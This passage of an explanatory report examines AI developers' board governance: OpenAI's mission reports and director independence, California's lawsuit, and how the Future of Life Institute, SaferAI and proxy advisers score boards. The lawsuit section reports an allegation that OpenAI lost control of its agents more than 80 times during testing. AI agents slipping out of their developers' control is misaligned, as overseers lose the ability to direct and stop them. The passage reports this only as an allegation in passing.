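Its case on independence is stronger, because the ties aren't disputed. The disagreement is about whether they could compromise a director's judgement, and OpenAI hasn't explained how the Group's board decides this.

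### The first annual report and California's lawsuit

OpenAI could clear up much of this in the public reports on progress towards its mission that the agreements require each year. The first was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI hadn't published it when the coalition wrote in September, and news outlets don't appear to have covered any such report since.

The memorandum specifies only that the report must contain evidence of progress, so OpenAI could comply without mentioning its directors. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to name the directors it considers independent, the standard it uses and the members of the three committees. The coalition also asked how directors who sit on both boards handle conflicts between their duties, and whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers. A board advised only by the company's lawyers may struggle to recognise when the company's interests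 differ from its own.

Members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior managers of the Group must be available every quarter. Neither side publishes what they discuss.

Bonta has since sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group over the Hugging Face attack. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards or oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's cover cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which also apply to companies without an agreement like OpenAI's.

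Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by handing over little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. In the memorandum, OpenAI promised to give his office timely information about its operations for their regular meetings. If the accusation is true, it is a reason to put less trust in the commitments that only OpenAI and the attorneys general can check. The lawsuit could also force OpenAI to produce records of what the SSC's members knew before the attack and what they did about it.

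## How outside reviewers score AI companies' boards

The two best-known scorecards of AI developers' governance are based mainly on legal structure and on what each company has written about oversight. They don't cover what directors earn, which shares they own or what business they do with the company. Proxy advisers, who tell investors how to vote, examine each director's ties, but only at listed companies.

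### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, including governance and accountability, for its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The table compares the governance grades with those from two earlier editions, the *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and the *AI Safety Index* (December 2025).

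| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A- | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C- | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D | C- | C- |
| Meta | D- | D | D+ |
| xAI | C- | D | F |

These governance grades are a limited measure of a company's board, because three of the four indicators are about whistleblowing. The fourth, "Company Structure & Mandate", covers a company's legal form, ownership and duties. The institute sets no weights, so each expert decides how much that indicator counts. If all four counted equally, company structure would make up a quarter of the governance grade and about 4% of the overall score.

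The experts also had little information about boards. The entire entry on Meta's structure reads "For-profit company", with no mention of Zuckerberg's control of the votes. The entry on OpenAI describes the Foundation's control of the company but not the overlap between the two boards. The only reference to directors' pay on that sheet is a quotation from a Nevada law that lets benefit corporations leave that pay out of their annual reports.

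The institute reused its July 2025 description of Anthropic, in which the Trust has yet to gain the right to elect a majority of the board. The Trust had held that right since February 2026, so the description was out of date. Anthropic's grade changed twice while this description stayed the same, so the changes must have come from the whistleblowing evidence or the experts' own judgement.

xAI's fall from C- to F may partly reflect a late discovery. The company gave up its benefit corporation status in May 2024, but this became widely known only in August 2025. The experts who graded xAI in July 2025 were therefore probably crediting it with a legal form it had already abandoned.

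The institute assesses board oversight separately, as a small part of its grade for safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. It notes that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can reverse management's decisions. Google DeepMind's framework names no board committee for risk, and xAI's identifies no oversight body. Meta's gives its board general oversight of compliance but doesn't specify whether directors can block a release.

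Besides public documents and news reports, the experts used companies' answers to a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that xAI did not. The survey is the companies' main chance to correct or add to the public evidence, but none of its sections is about the board. They cover whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models and safety practices.

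In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asks companies about their financial, governance and commercial ties to the outside organisations that test their models. It could also ask about directors' conflicts of interest.

### SaferAI's percentages

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, uses fixed criteria instead of an expert panel's overall impression. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 companies, based only on their published frameworks, on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scores higher for writing that it "will" do something than for writing that it "may" do it.

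These are the results for governance as a whole and for the two criteria closest to the work of a board:

| Developer | Governance overall | Board committee overseeing risk | Oversight body outside the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 90% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Meta | 15% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | 10% or less | 10% |

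OpenAI scored 90% because its Safety and Security Committee can demand information and overrule management. Anthropic's board approved changes to the company's safety policy and received reports on risk, but the policy named no risk committee. Anthropic scored well on the other criterion because of the Trust.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) included the weights in an earlier version of these scores, published in July 2025. Each of the two criteria counts for 2.5% of a company's total. On the two combined, Anthropic scored 50% for oversight and OpenAI 45%, although their arrangements are very different. The Institute credited OpenAI for having directors who can stop a release, and Anthropic for having trustees who choose directors, though the trustees mostly can't stop a release themselves.

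None of SaferAI's 20 governance criteria covers directors' pay, shareholdings or business ties, so OpenAI could keep its 90% score even if it filled its safety committee with the chief executives of its largest suppliers and paid them entirely in shares.

The scores also go out of date quickly. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's May 2025 framework, and by October 2026 the company had a safety and risk committee of two outside directors. That committee would raise Anthropic's score only if the framework mentioned it.

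### Why the reviewers disagree about Google DeepMind

Of the five developers, Google DeepMind ranks third for governance in the Future of Life Institute's latest grades and last in SaferAI's. The rankings differ because the two reviewers count different things, but neither found a board risk committee in the company's framework.

For example, the institute gave Google's whistleblowing policy 5.6 out of 10, more than OpenAI's 5.4, partly because Google's survey response included unpublished details. SaferAI gives no credit for a policy outside the framework.

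Stelling and colleagues also marked Google DeepMind down for phrases in its framework such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". They gave Meta 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%, but the institute put Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues say such differences arise because they focus on explicit commitments, while other reviewers also count safety research and reports on individual models.

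A company can lose points without changing how it works. Google DeepMind's score for oversight by a body outside the board fell from 50% in July 2025 to 10% by December. Its earlier framework had named internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council, which may have continued as before, but the newer one referred only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies".

The institute's grade is probably the better guide to Google DeepMind's safety work as a whole, and SaferAI's is probably the better guide to what outsiders could hold the company to. Readers can't learn much about Alphabet's directors from either one. The directors may discuss AI risk in one of the board's ordinary committees, but an outsider couldn't tell from the framework whether they do.

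### How proxy advisers judge directors

Large investors own shares in thousands of companies and can't study every board election, so many buy advice from ISS or Glass Lewis, the two biggest proxy advisers. Both judge for themselves whether each director is independent, and some of their limits are much stricter than Nasdaq's. Under ISS's US guidelines, a director who sells the company more than $10,000 of professional services a year is not independent. Glass Lewis generally sets the limit at $50,000 for a director's personal services, while Nasdaq allows up to $120,000.

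The treatment of directors with ties to customers could matter most at AI developers. Nasdaq's limit on payments depends on the revenue of the company being paid, while Glass Lewis's usual limit is 1% of either company's revenue. For Narasimhan, the Novartis chief executive on Anthropic's board, using Glass Lewis's limit would lower the threshold from about $3.4 billion to roughly $500 million, because Novartis has less revenue than Anthropic.

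If OpenAI listed its shares, the same test could affect two of its directors, Bret Taylor and Adam D'Angelo, who are the chief executives of Sierra and Quora. Glass Lewis could classify either man as "affiliated" rather than independent if his company spends more than 1% of its revenue on OpenAI's models, which seems likely. ISS largely follows the stock exchanges' percentages for business dealings, so it might accept both as independent.

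Glass Lewis also considers large donations to a university where a director is a professor. Donations like these helped persuade the judge in *Oracle*, but Nasdaq's bright-line tests don't cover them unless the director helps run the university.

Neither adviser treats ordinary board fees as a threat to independence. ISS looks for directors paid far more than their peers, roughly the top 2–3% at comparable companies. If pay stays that high without a good explanation, ISS may oppose the directors who approved it. A $140,000 fee would be unremarkable at a large company under this approach.

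The advisers have the least influence over the Trust's four seats on Anthropic's board and over the boards of Meta and SpaceX. At each of the latter two companies, one person controls the votes, though a large protest vote might still embarrass the board into explaining itself.

Glass Lewis's view of individual directors may also become harder to find. The firm announced in 2025 that in 2027 it would replace its standard voting recommendations with advice tailored to each client.

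### Boards that score well on paper

A company can describe an excellent system of oversight and then not use it, and both reviewers admit that this limits their scorecards. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the evaluation results its framework had promised. They also say they checked whether a company had committed to a process, not whether the process was any good.

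OpenAI scored 90%, and its safety committee has used its authority to ask for delays, but the Foundation has no visible staff dedicated to overseeing the company. SaferAI's criteria cover whether an executive risk officer has enough resources, but not whether the directors who are supposed to check the executives do.

SaferAI scores how companies report risks to senior management and the board, and it gave OpenAI and Anthropic 75% each. OpenAI earned its score for reports to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group that advises management. A company can therefore do well on this criterion even if its directors see very little of this reporting.

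Under the Anthropic policy the institute reviewed in 2026, the reports normally reach the board and the Trust after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, have approved them. Directors who learn of a decision this late can still object, but they would have to reverse a decision that has already been made.

The policy makes an exception when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that it adds little to the risk its competitors already create. The board and the Trust must then both approve the risk report. This gives the trustees power over some decisions, which neither scorecard would show by noting only that the Trust exists.

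OpenAI's board in 2023 shows how a review of legal structure alone can miss a board's weaknesses. Such a review would have rated the board highly, because a nonprofit controlled the company and investors' profits were capped. But the directors were poorly informed, and they lost their fight with Altman within days.

Scorecards can also encourage companies to improve their written frameworks instead of their boards. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best governance commitment on every criterion would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%. They suggest the gap may exist because companies haven't adopted practices already common in other industries. This is encouraging if companies adopt those practices, but they could close much of the gap just by rewriting their frameworks.

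Records of decisions would be harder to fake. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) asks AI developers to publish a governance map and a decision register, and argues that these would show competitors how the developers are governed rather than what their models can do. If a register listed which releases directors reviewed, what they saw beforehand and whether they asked for changes, outside reviewers could score a board on its work. They would still need to know the directors' pay and business ties to judge how freely the directors decided.
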